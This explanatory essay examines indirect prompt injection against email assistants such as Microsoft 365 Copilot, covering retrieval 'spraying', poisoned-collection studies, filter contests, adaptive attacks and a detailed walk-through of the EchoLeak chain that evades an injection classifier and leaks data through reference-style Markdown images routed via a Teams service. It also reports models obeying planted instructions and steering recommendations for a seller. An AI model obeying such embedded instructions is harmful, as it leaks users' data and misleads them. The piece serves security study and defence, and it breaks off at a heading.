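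In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, covers actions as well as theft. Under it, the manager's assistant couldn't open contracts or write to her colleagues while reading the stranger's email. It also couldn't compare his offer with her present contract, even though that is a sensible request. The rule wouldn't prevent a false summary, since a model needs no privileges to repeat a false statement.

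### Can the flaw be fixed?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command written in SQL. If the two are alike, there is reason for optimism. Websites suffered from SQL injection for years, with attacks peaking around 2010 by David C's account. It is now rare because programmers learned to send commands and data separately.

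David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar cure. Databases handle commands and data differently, so their makers could enforce the distinction. Language models have no such distinction, and training them to favour their instructions, marking outside text and scanning for attacks are all attempts to impose one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but in David C's view a model's confusion has to be managed as a continuing risk. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

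*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) treats the attack on Copilot more as an engineering problem. It traces the attack through a chain of failed defences and proposes a repair for each kind of defence: separating the parts of the prompt, filtering input and output better, making access depend on where text came from, and tightening the list of permitted servers. Past attacks give this approach some support. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them.

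The vendors usually closed the route that the data had taken, which leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. Willison thinks the comparison with SQL injection describes the cause correctly, but he says that nobody yet knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability. He is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security an attacker keeps trying until he finds one of the other 5%.

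So the two camps disagree less than their comparisons suggest. Microsoft can completely fix ordinary bugs, such as a link filter that misses a format or a server that forwards requests. But current models tend to follow instructions in the text they read, and I know of no vendor here that claims to have removed this tendency.

 

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model behaves unpredictably, but says that detecting prompt injections deterministically is still an open research problem. It advises developers to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

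That policy also affects which attacks count as vulnerabilities. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft or unintended actions. A summary with the wrong termination date is neither of these, although the manager's company could lose a contract because of it.

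## How does a stranger's email reach the model?

The stranger's email can get into the model's context in two ways. The manager may ask about the email itself, or she may ask about something else and the product's search retrieves it from her mailbox as relevant.

### When she asks about the email itself

A request such as "what came in this morning?" selects messages by date, so a stranger only has to send an email that morning for the model to read it, much as if the user had opened the email and pressed Summarize. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ReLeak as this kind of attack, in which the victim asks Copilot to manage the inbox and Copilot reads the attacker's command while doing so. *r* is close to 1 for a manager who asks for a digest of all her new mail every morning.

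Chang and colleagues point out that in published experiments, researchers often made the hostile text the "latest email" and had the user ask for that email, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words. We can learn little from these experiments about a manager who asks about delivery dates and has never heard of the sender.

### How the search ranks text

When she asks about something else, the email has to compete with everything in her mailbox. The numbers in an embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The usual way to compare a question *q* with a stored text *t* is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

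sim(*q*, *t*) = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| |*t*|)

Here *q* · *t* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*q*| is the length of the arrow. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

The product scores the stored texts and gives the model the *k* highest-scoring ones, a rule called top-*k* selection. Chang and colleagues set *k* to 5. The basic rule has no minimum score, so five texts reach the model even if nothing in the mailbox answers the question. A hostile email only needs to outscore the fifth-best of the other texts, which may be a poor match.

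These systems split long texts into chunks and consider each chunk separately for retrieval. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) examined the software that developers commonly use to build them. The paper's default set-up used chunks of up to 1,000 characters, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 200 so that a cut was less likely to break up an answer. A long email therefore has several chances of being retrieved, one for each chunk.

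### A worked example

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, so that each text is an arrow of length 1 on a page, and the arrow's angle represents the text's meaning. The manager asks three questions, at 0°, 60° and 120°. For each question, the best ordinary document scores 0.80, and the product passes only the highest-scoring text to the model.

| Question | Best ordinary document | Email stored as one chunk, at 60° | Best of three chunks, at 10°, 60° and 110° |
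|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Each score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector and the chunk's vector. The email ranks first only for the middle question when it is stored as one chunk, but it ranks first for every question when it is split into three, because its score is then about 0.98 (cos 10°).

A chunk scores above 0.80 for any question within about 37° of it, since cos 37° ≈ 0.80. One chunk covers an arc of 74°, and the three together cover about 174° without a gap. If the ordinary documents scored 0.99, the two outer chunks would rank below them, so the result depends as much on the rest of the mailbox as on the email.

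Real embedding spaces are far larger. The open models that Chang and colleagues tested use between 768 and 4,096 numbers for each text. Three chunks would cover very little of such a space, so an attacker has to choose which topics to cover.

### What Aim Labs showed, and what it assumed

Ravia's team at Aim Labs called this tactic "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia says an attacker can send either many emails on different topics or one very long email that the product will cut into chunks. For EchoLeak, the team sent one long email with sections on ordinary workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence. Every section repeated the instructions, so the attack could work even if the product retrieved only one chunk.

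Covering more topics in one email raises the attacker's chance of having it retrieved. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of ten topics has a 5% chance of coming up in the manager's questions this month, independently of the others, and the matching section always ranks high enough to be retrieved. An email on one topic then has a 5% chance of retrieval, and an email on all ten has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

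Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about "various topics", but he doesn't give the number of questions or the success rate, or compare the email with one on a single topic. Because Copilot's retrieval engine isn't public, his explanation also assumes that it searches by embeddings alone. Copilot runs a keyword search too, and headings made of the words employees type into their questions would rank well in that. The test therefore shows that the layout worked on Copilot, but not why.

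The team also tried a subtler method on a different embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. They expected that small random changes to a text's spelling would change its embedding but leave the text readable to a language model. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. Altered copies of one message might therefore spread across many topics. The team didn't use this against Copilot because, without knowing its embedding model, they couldn't tell where the copies' embeddings would be. The 0.7 figure may not hold for Copilot, and it wouldn't be a low score on every embedding model, since each has its own scale. In one test by Chang and colleagues, hostile text scored about −0.1 before they tuned it and up to 0.76 afterwards.

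### Poisoned collections

Researchers had studied the same problem in collections of documents before anyone attacked Copilot this way. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who plants texts to make a system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as that Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI. They derived two conditions that each text must meet. The text must be similar enough to the question for the search to return it (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the false answer once it is in the context (the generation condition). The two can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which doesn't supply the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

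The system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions in one collection when five texts per question were planted among 2.7 million clean ones. The attacker couldn't see the collection or query the system, but did know the questions. Five texts per question is a generous allowance, and when Chang and colleagues tried the method with a single text and a small open model, it succeeded 58% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack designed to use only one text per question, which suits an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

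De Stefano and colleagues tested how well this works in a complete system, using 119 questions, a matching Wikipedia article for each, and 3,000 unrelated articles. One untuned planted article produced only the false answer 19% of the time, and an answer containing both the true and false versions another 19%. Adding the expected question immediately before the false statement raised the rate of false-only answers to 39%. Putting the question at the top of the article raised it to only 24%, probably because chunking then tended to separate the question from the false statement. Planting two untuned articles worked about as well as planting one tuned article.

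These results seem to contradict Chang and colleagues' finding that untuned hostile text was never retrieved. The difference is what the text was about. Chang and colleagues planted a bare instruction to answer "Yes" to everything, which resembles no ordinary question. De Stefano and colleagues planted articles on the subject of the question, and on average about two of the six chunks that reached the model came from the planted article. The stranger's email is about supplier contracts, so it is closer to the second case. It may need no tuning to compete for retrieval when the manager asks about those contracts.

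### One planted email

The January 2026 study by Chang and colleagues is the most thorough on this step. They split the hostile text into a "trigger fragment", which serves only to get the text retrieved, and an "attack fragment", which contains the instructions. To find a trigger, their program generates thousands of random ten-token strings and keeps the 20% that bring the text closest to the expected question. It then makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next batch, and repeats the process thirty times.

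They tested the method on eleven public collections, from 26,000 scientific papers to 8.8 million web passages, planting one text for each of 100 questions per collection. On seven collections, triggers of five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five results almost every time. Two harder collections needed about fifteen tokens to reach success rates that were typically above 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but success depended on how well the clean documents matched the question. In the collection of web passages, the fifth-best clean document scored 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

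The attacker also doesn't have to guess the question word for word. Rewording it cut retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most collections. Guessing the wrong embedding model can reduce retrieval much more, depending on which model the attacker used to build the trigger. Triggers built on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested, whereas those built on one small open model rarely worked on OpenAI's.

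For the email test, the researchers took one employee's mail from the Enron archive, which became public after the energy company collapsed, and planted one email for each of ten questions. The assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models, and could search mail, send it, look up contacts and run programs. In the strongest version, the email contained the trigger, the expected question and the instructions. The search returned it in at least 98% of runs, yet the attack's success varied enormously:

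| What the email told the assistant to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Include a phishing link in mail it sends | 84% | 74% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| The same, with several cooperating agents | 80% | 36% |

The paper's abstract leads with the 80% figure, which applies only to a group of agents that divide the work between them. A single GPT-4o assistant almost never ran the program. Retrieval hardly varied, so the rates in the table mostly reflect how often the models followed the instructions.

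The tuned trigger also mattered less in the mailbox than in the big collections. In four of the five tasks, an email that began with the expected question reached the top five every time. It often failed only in the fifth, where the instructions were for a self-copying message. Reaching the top five depended mostly on knowing what the employee would ask, which an outsider would have to guess.

### Why a mailbox isn't a web collection

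Anyone can add a page to the web, and a search system may serve it to everybody. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) note in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that one poisoned document in a shared collection can affect every user whose question retrieves it. An email to the manager, however, affects only her searches, so the stranger has to write to each person he wants to reach, or to a shared mailbox.

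Her mailbox is also repetitive. A negotiation leaves dozens of messages that quote one another, and all of them compete with the stranger's email when she asks about that negotiation. De Stefano and colleagues found that redundant genuine material made their attacks less effective. The stranger's email competes with few messages when she asks about something her mailbox barely covers, such as a product she has never bought.

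A product can also use an email's date, its sender, and the mail filter that processes it before the assistant does. If the product's search favours recent mail, the stranger has an advantage for a few days, then loses it until he writes again. A junk filter can remove the email before it enters the index. It is more likely to catch spraying done with many emails than with one long email, because a burst of mail from one new address is a familiar sign of spam.

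Ranking by sender could do more. In the worked example, the product could deduct 0.25 from the score of any message from someone the manager has never written to. The three chunks would then score 0.73, 0.75 and 0.73, and the ordinary document would come first every time. If the product passed five texts to the model instead of one, the email would still get in whenever fewer than five others scored higher. The deduction would also lower the ranking of genuine offers from new suppliers, and it would not stop an attacker who had broken into the existing supplier's account.

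### What researchers have measured

Chang and colleagues tested only search by embeddings and acknowledge that their attack might be weakened by adding keyword search or by re-ranking the results with a slower, more accurate model. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that keyword search would help much. They planted pages in a collection of scientific abstracts and used old methods of raising a page's search ranking, such as repeating the query's words in the title. Without a defence, the planted page was among the top ten results in 94% of cases with keyword search and 92% with a combined search. However, the combined search used an older statistical measure of meaning rather than a modern embedding model, and they didn't test the tuned triggers.

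They then added a screen between the search and the model. It scores each result's risk based on its relevance, its signs of search manipulation and how much it reads like an instruction, and it replaces high-risk results with the next ones down the ranking. With the screen in place, the planted pages reached the top ten in 16% of cases with keyword search and 15% with combined search. The screen wrongly removed about 0.6% of clean results, which is low for a search engine but could still cause a manager to miss an order. Some types of instruction worded like ordinary questions still got through about half the time, and the attackers in the test didn't adapt to the screen. Chang and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural text failed once the attacker adapted to it.

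None of these studies measured the effect of a junk filter or of ranking by sender. Zhou and colleagues state that their collection had no information on freshness or the publisher's reputation, and Chang and colleagues put their emails straight into the archive. Microsoft says that Copilot's ranking takes account of the people a user works with most, but it hasn't published how it weighs this against a close match in meaning. To measure these effects, researchers would have to send the same hostile emails from familiar and unfamiliar addresses, through a working mail filter, into a full mailbox, and count how often the assistant retrieved each one.

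## How often do models obey instructions in an email, and do filters stop it?

Once the search has put the stranger's email in the context, the model may report the email's instructions, ignore them or follow them. Researchers have found that models obey anywhere from 0% to more than 95% of the time. Much of the difference comes from how hard the attacker tried and what the assistant was doing.

### A contest on a simulated mailbox

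The contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues is the large test closest to the manager's situation. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made about 371,000 submissions. In a second phase that spring, another 110 teams made about 91,000. The organisers have published all 208,095 distinct emails.

The contest had four levels, and the simulated user made a fixed request at each. At level 1 she asked for a summary of her two latest emails, and at level 2 of her ten latest. The hostile email was always among them. At levels 3 and 4 she asked about a project or a quarterly budget, and a search picked the ten most relevant emails. At the first three levels, contestants had to make the assistant send a specified word to a specified address. At level 4, they had to make it find a profit forecast in another email and send that, which is much like stealing the manager's contract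 price.

The organisers ran every level on two models, Microsoft's small open model Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was hardest to mislead at level 1, where it had only two emails to read. The organisers suggest that its training to resist such instructions may become less effective as the context gets longer. If so, the manager takes less risk when she summarises one short thread than when she asks about her whole mailbox, even if the hostile email is in the context both times. But the hostile email came last at level 1 and in the middle at level 2, so its position may also explain part of the result.

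### Ranking, marking and filtering

A developer can train a model to rank its sources of instruction. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini with an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from tools and documents. In some training examples, low-ranking text conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking one. Meta trained SecAlign, a model built to resist prompt injection, on pairs of answers to text containing an injected instruction. The training rewarded the answer that ignored the instruction over the one that obeyed it.

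Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text, needs no training. The contest's version used random delimiters and replaced the spaces between words with a random string. Almost no attacks on Phi-3 succeeded when spotlighting was on and the context was long. The organisers suspect that Phi-3 could no longer understand the text. If so, it would also have summarised it poorly.

A product can also filter emails before the model acts on them. The usual filter is a classifier, a separate model that scores how much a text resembles a prompt injection, and the product blocks anything above a threshold. Microsoft offers developers one called Prompt Shields, which it trained on private data. Copilot has its own, the XPIA classifier, which EchoLeak got past in 2025. XPIA stands for "cross-prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic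 Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses Prompt Shields together with spotlighting and hardened system prompts.

The contest tested Prompt Shields and two other filters, TaskTracker and an "LLM judge". TaskTracker checks for signs that a model's task has changed by comparing the numbers the model computes internally before and after it reads the emails. The LLM judge is a second language model that the organisers used to check each email for an injection.

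| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attacks it detected | Genuine emails it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Doesn't detect | Doesn't detect |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 76% | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 99.4% | 5% |
| All together | 17% | 99.8% | 10% |

The "teams" column is for GPT-4o-mini at level 4. The "detected" column comes from the organisers' rerun of the filters on about 25,000 first-phase emails that had made the assistant use its email tool. The last column comes from a separate test on 1,000 Enron archive emails, and some filters may have had different thresholds in that test.

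The judge detected 99.4% of the attacks, yet about a third of the teams beat it. Both figures can be right because a team could keep submitting attacks until one worked.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened every defence and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. No team beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences on. This is the most encouraging result in the contest, although the phase covered only the two summary levels. The organisers also changed so much at once that they can't tell which change helped. The updated text classifier detected only 49% of the second-phase attacks that triggered the email tool, compared with 68% of those from the first phase.

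### Why an ordinary business email is hard to classify

One successful entry read like a note from a stressed colleague who asked whether the recipient had sent a confirmation to a contact, said the boss was shouting at him, and promised pizza and beer. It did not mention ignoring previous instructions.

Genuine mail is full of such requests, so the wording alone doesn't reveal an attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a better filter would check whether the sender is addressing the user or the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the action the assistant is about to take. A classifier that receives only the email can't take the manager's request into account.

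The company could lower the classifier's threshold to catch more attacks, but it would also flag more genuine mail. Suppose the manager receives 1,000 genuine emails in a month and one hostile one. With all the filters on and a 10% false alarm rate, the product would flag about 100 genuine emails along with the attack. If it silently left flagged emails out of its answers, she could miss an order. If it warned her instead, about 100 of the 101 warnings would be wrong, and she would soon stop reading them.

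### A banking assistant that leaks personal data

Many studies of this kind use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel. It has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases in which an attacker tries to interfere. It measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the assistant still completes the user's task. The second measure matters because an assistant could block every attack by refusing every task.

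Alizadeh and colleagues tested six models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with a planted message telling the assistant to email the customer's personal data to an outside address. They counted an attack as successful if any sensitive item leaked. Most of the models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama-4 did so in 40%. These models are now old, so the rates are more useful for comparing attacks than for judging today's products.

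Leak rates depended heavily on what the message requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the message didn't request a password, but never when it requested only the password. Several models that refused to give the password alone gave it when the message also requested two other items. A contract price looks more like an account balance than a password, so models' caution about passwords may do little to protect it.

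For most models, the share of tasks completed also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack. The manager's assistant could therefore fail to do what she asked even when the stranger's attack failed.

The researchers then added defences to GPT-4o, and two of these stopped every attack on the 16 tasks. One was a classifier from the security firm ProtectAI, and the other was "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text. But when the researchers wrote 32 more banking tasks, no defence stopped every attack. Sandwiching lost most of its effect. The classifier still blocked nearly all the attacks, but the assistant completed far fewer of its genuine tasks.

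### Attacks fitted to the defence

These banking tests were static, meaning the researchers ran a fixed set of attacks against each defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Static tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but a defence can do well in them because nobody designed the attacks to beat it.

How often a model obeys depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's emails against models that the contest hadn't used. SecAlign obeyed 32% of them and GPT-5 about 23%. On earlier benchmarks with template attacks, SecAlign had obeyed fewer than 5%, and GPT-5 had obeyed at most 0.2% on the benchmarks that tested agents. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques that had worked in the contest. Without revision, 18% of these worked on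 GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

The most thorough adaptive test is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules. One of their programs used a language model to revise a hostile message repeatedly, scoring each version and keeping the best. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

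Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. When the adaptive program wrote the attacks, their success rate rose above 95% against both defences, and from 2% to 96% against SecAlign. ProtectAI's classifier had stopped every attack on the 16 banking tasks, but it failed more than 90% of the time against the program, as did Google's commercial filter, Model Armor. PIGuard, the best of the four classifiers, failed 71% of the time. These rates are for attacks that the program had already refined, so an attacker's first draft would succeed much less often.

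Many of the messages that worked presented the malicious action as a routine part of the job. In one, the attacker claimed that company policy required the assistant to delete a certain file whenever it moved a meeting. A classifier that flagged such messages would also flag a lot of legitimate office email.

A cleverer design called MELON did little better. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text, because the second run didn't include the user's request. The attack program beat MELON 76% of the time without being given any details of the design, by finding messages that happened to take effect only in the normal run. When given the full design, it succeeded 95% of the time.

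Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that an untrusted sender lacks. They did not tightly limit computing power, and when the program attacked a classifier, it could see the classifier's confidence in each version of an attack. However, the human contestants had limited feedback and collectively succeeded in every case, while the program succeeded in 69% of a comparable subset. The researchers still recommend classifiers, which stop unsophisticated attacks, as one layer of defence.

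They also give a reason to think that training could improve. In image recognition research, training against a fixed list of attacks failed. Models did become more robust, at least to the type of attack used in training, when a program kept improving the attacks as the models learned.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI now trains its models in roughly this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model, describes training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's internal tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI dropped two older tests, including one on connectors, because recent models had scored almost perfectly on them.

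Tests from outside OpenAI are better evidence, since OpenAI trains its models against its own attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic report results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in hijacking AI agents. The team that reported on one such contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes.

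The table combines these results with Anthropic's tests on graphical interfaces and browsers. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and the browser figures for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Gray Swan figures from the Opus 5 card.

| Model | Test | Safeguards | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
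| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | Not quoted | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser | Off | 31.5% | Not quoted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | On | 0.5% | Not quoted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | Not quoted | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan | Not quoted | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
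| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan | On | Not quoted | 8.5% within 15 |

The figures for Opus 5 and Astra are far apart, but they can't be compared directly because the companies evidently ran slightly different tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, Anthropic's card reports 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%. Each card shows a clear improvement over that company's previous model.

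The results also depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which did badly with a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board with posts telling it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed the posts in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

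Safeguards around the model account for much of the progress in protecting browser agents. In an earlier test by Anthropic, an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

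That headline goes further than the evidence. According to the same article, OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI describes the Gray Swan test as 1,810 attacks selected from contests earlier in 2026. People wrote these attacks with ingenuity, but replaying them against a newer model is closer to a static test than to what Nasr and colleagues did. Skilled attackers working directly on Opus 5 or Astra would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest, though nothing here indicates that their success rate would return to 90%.

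### Why a low rate still matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older Gray Swan results that we can check against this formula. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

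The measured rates are lower because the attempts aren't independent. Attacks almost always fail in some situations but soon succeed in others. If nothing works in half the situations and each attempt succeeds 9.4% of the time in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%. But the chance of at least one success is then about 31% for ten attempts and 50% for a hundred, which is much closer to what Gray Swan found. Persistence still helps an attacker a great deal, though less than the simple formula predicts.

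Each email the stranger sends is one attempt. In the earlier example with invented numbers, he wrote to 1,000 people, 180 of his emails reached a model, and the model obeyed 18, which led to nine thefts. If the model obeyed only 0.2% of the time, as Opus 5 did in the Gray Swan test, he could expect 0.18 thefts per thousand recipients and would have to write to 50,000 people to expect nine. Sending that many emails costs little, but he couldn't fit them to each recipient's work, and junk filters are good at recognising mass mailings. A low rate therefore protects the manager well against an attacker who would accept any victim.

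It protects her less against someone who targets only her company, because he needs only one success and can write to her and her colleagues for months, changing the subject each time.

### Steering a recommendation

A supplier's rival may benefit from getting the manager's assistant to recommend him, without stealing anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied proactive assistants, which suggest products and next steps without a separate request each time. The attacker is a seller who controls only the text attached to his own product. He knows nothing about the user and can't change the facts listed about any product.

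In his text, the seller tells the assistant to keep his product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to whatever the assistant knows about the user's needs, and offer help with adopting it. He doesn't know why his product might suit this user, but the assistant can work that out for him from her notes and history.

GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six language models, including GPT-5, played the user. Each user chose among three products that all met her basic requirements. In a third of the 144 cases, the seller's product was the weaker choice on quality and cost. Compared with neutral text, the seller's directions raised the share of users who chose his product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three simulated environments. Accurately connecting the product to the user's needs had more effect than adding detail to the proposal.

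These effects are large, but language models playing users may be easier to persuade than a purchasing manager with a budget. Newer models may also be less willing than GPT-5 to follow a seller's directions. A more lasting problem is that everything in the assistant's proposal can be true. A filter that checks whether an action fits the user's task would not flag a recommendation the user asked for, and no data has to leave the company.

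### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments tested attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Workspace. A system card reports how a model performed in its developer's own tests, but Microsoft adds its own instructions, search and filters to the models it uses. The Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card cover coding, tool use and computer use, so the results may not predict how often even the same model would obey instructions in an email it was summarising.

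The contest made some things easier for the attacker than they would be in a real company. The organisers put the emails straight into a small invented mailbox with no junk filter. The simulated user asked the same question every time. The assistant could also send mail unprompted, which Copilot isn't meant to do.

Other simplifications made the attacker's work harder. Only a correct call to the email tool counted as success, so contestants couldn't succeed by getting data out through a link or an image. They had one fixed goal, while a real attacker can settle for whatever he can get from the assistant. A real mailbox is also long and untidy, which may help him if other models, as GPT-4o-mini is, are easier to mislead in a long context.

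The tests also count only attacks that try to direct the assistant. An email that states a false termination date as fact contains no instruction for a model to follow or a filter to detect, so the success rates above would not include it.

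## How did one email take company data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot?

In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security published an attack on the real Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could send a user one email, wait for them to ask Copilot an ordinary question, and receive data from Copilot's context on an outside server. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The same team published three more attacks on Copilot, under the name ReLeak, on 3 December 2026, after the networking firm Cato Networks had bought Aim.

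Ravia, who heads the team that discovered EchoLeak, wrote the first-hand account of the attack. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, later wrote a case study of it. Ravia's team had to defeat several separate defences, which they did one at a time.

### An email addressed to a person

The first defence was the XPIA classifier, Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, which should have stopped the email before the model read it. The team worded the email's instructions as if they were for the employee receiving it, without mentioning AI or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through.

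The model followed the instructions in the text, which the classifier had treated as a message between two people. According to Ravia, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, and the ability that made the model useful for office work also made it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions.

Ravia says this step was easy, and he blames a shortage of training data. An injected instruction can be about any subject, in any tone or language, and there are few good collections of real ones for a classifier to learn from. He thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect, though not impossible. The email also had to appear in Copilot's search results, which the team managed by covering many workplace topics in one long message.

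### A link that carries a secret

At this point the attacker's instructions are in the model's context, but he has no data. The team's first idea was to get the data out through a link. A web address can end with query parameters, extra values that websites use for things like search terms. The email contained instructions for the model to write a link to the attacker's server with the data in these parameters. If the purchasing manager's contract price were €41.20, the address might end with that number, and the server would log it when she clicked the link.

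Microsoft had designed Copilot to remove links to outside sites from its answers before the user could click them, but the way it recognised links had a weakness.

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, bold text, links and images. The app then displays the formatted answer. Copilot's filter recognised the usual form of Markdown link, in which the address comes directly after the visible words. It missed reference-style links, in which the address is on a separate line and a label connects it to the words, like a footnote number. The app still made these links clickable.

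Mistakes like this are common when one program checks a text and another interprets it. The check is reliable only if it recognises everything the second program will act on. A filter that examined the links after the app had interpreted the notation would not have depended on how the model wrote them.

The team now had a complete attack, but it needed the manager to click a link.

### An image needs no click

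Ravia's team next had Copilot write an image instead of a link, because a browser fetches a page's images automatically. Markdown uses almost the same notation for both, and the filter missed reference-style images too. The browser would try to request the attacker's address, with the price in it, as soon as the answer appeared on the manager's screen. That request would deliver the price even if no picture came back.

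This time Copilot's content security policy stopped the attack. Web developers use these policies to limit what hostile content can do if it gets onto their pages. Copilot's policy listed the servers from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser sent it nothing.

The researchers could still make the browser request any address on a listed domain. They needed a server on one of those domains that would forward the request to their own server. It had to do this by itself, because a browser that expects an image won't run any code it receives.

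The team tried SharePoint first, where any customer, including an attacker, has a permitted address. Microsoft had already closed the simplest routes by stopping customers from running their own server code on a SharePoint site or passing the parameters in an address to an automated workflow. The team then found a SharePoint function that fetches material from other websites to embed in a page. It would contact the attacker's server, but only if the victim had connected to her SharePoint account and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

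A Microsoft Teams service could do the same job without an invitation. It fetched content from an outside address on request, as chat programs often do to preview a linked page. In the finished attack, the model wrote an image address that pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address, which in turn contained the stolen data. The manager's browser would contact Teams, because Teams was on the list, and Teams would contact the attacker's server.

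The first version of the attack needed a click and the second needed an accepted invitation, but this version needed neither. The final request came from Microsoft's servers, so a firewall at the manager's company couldn't have blocked it.

### What the email could take

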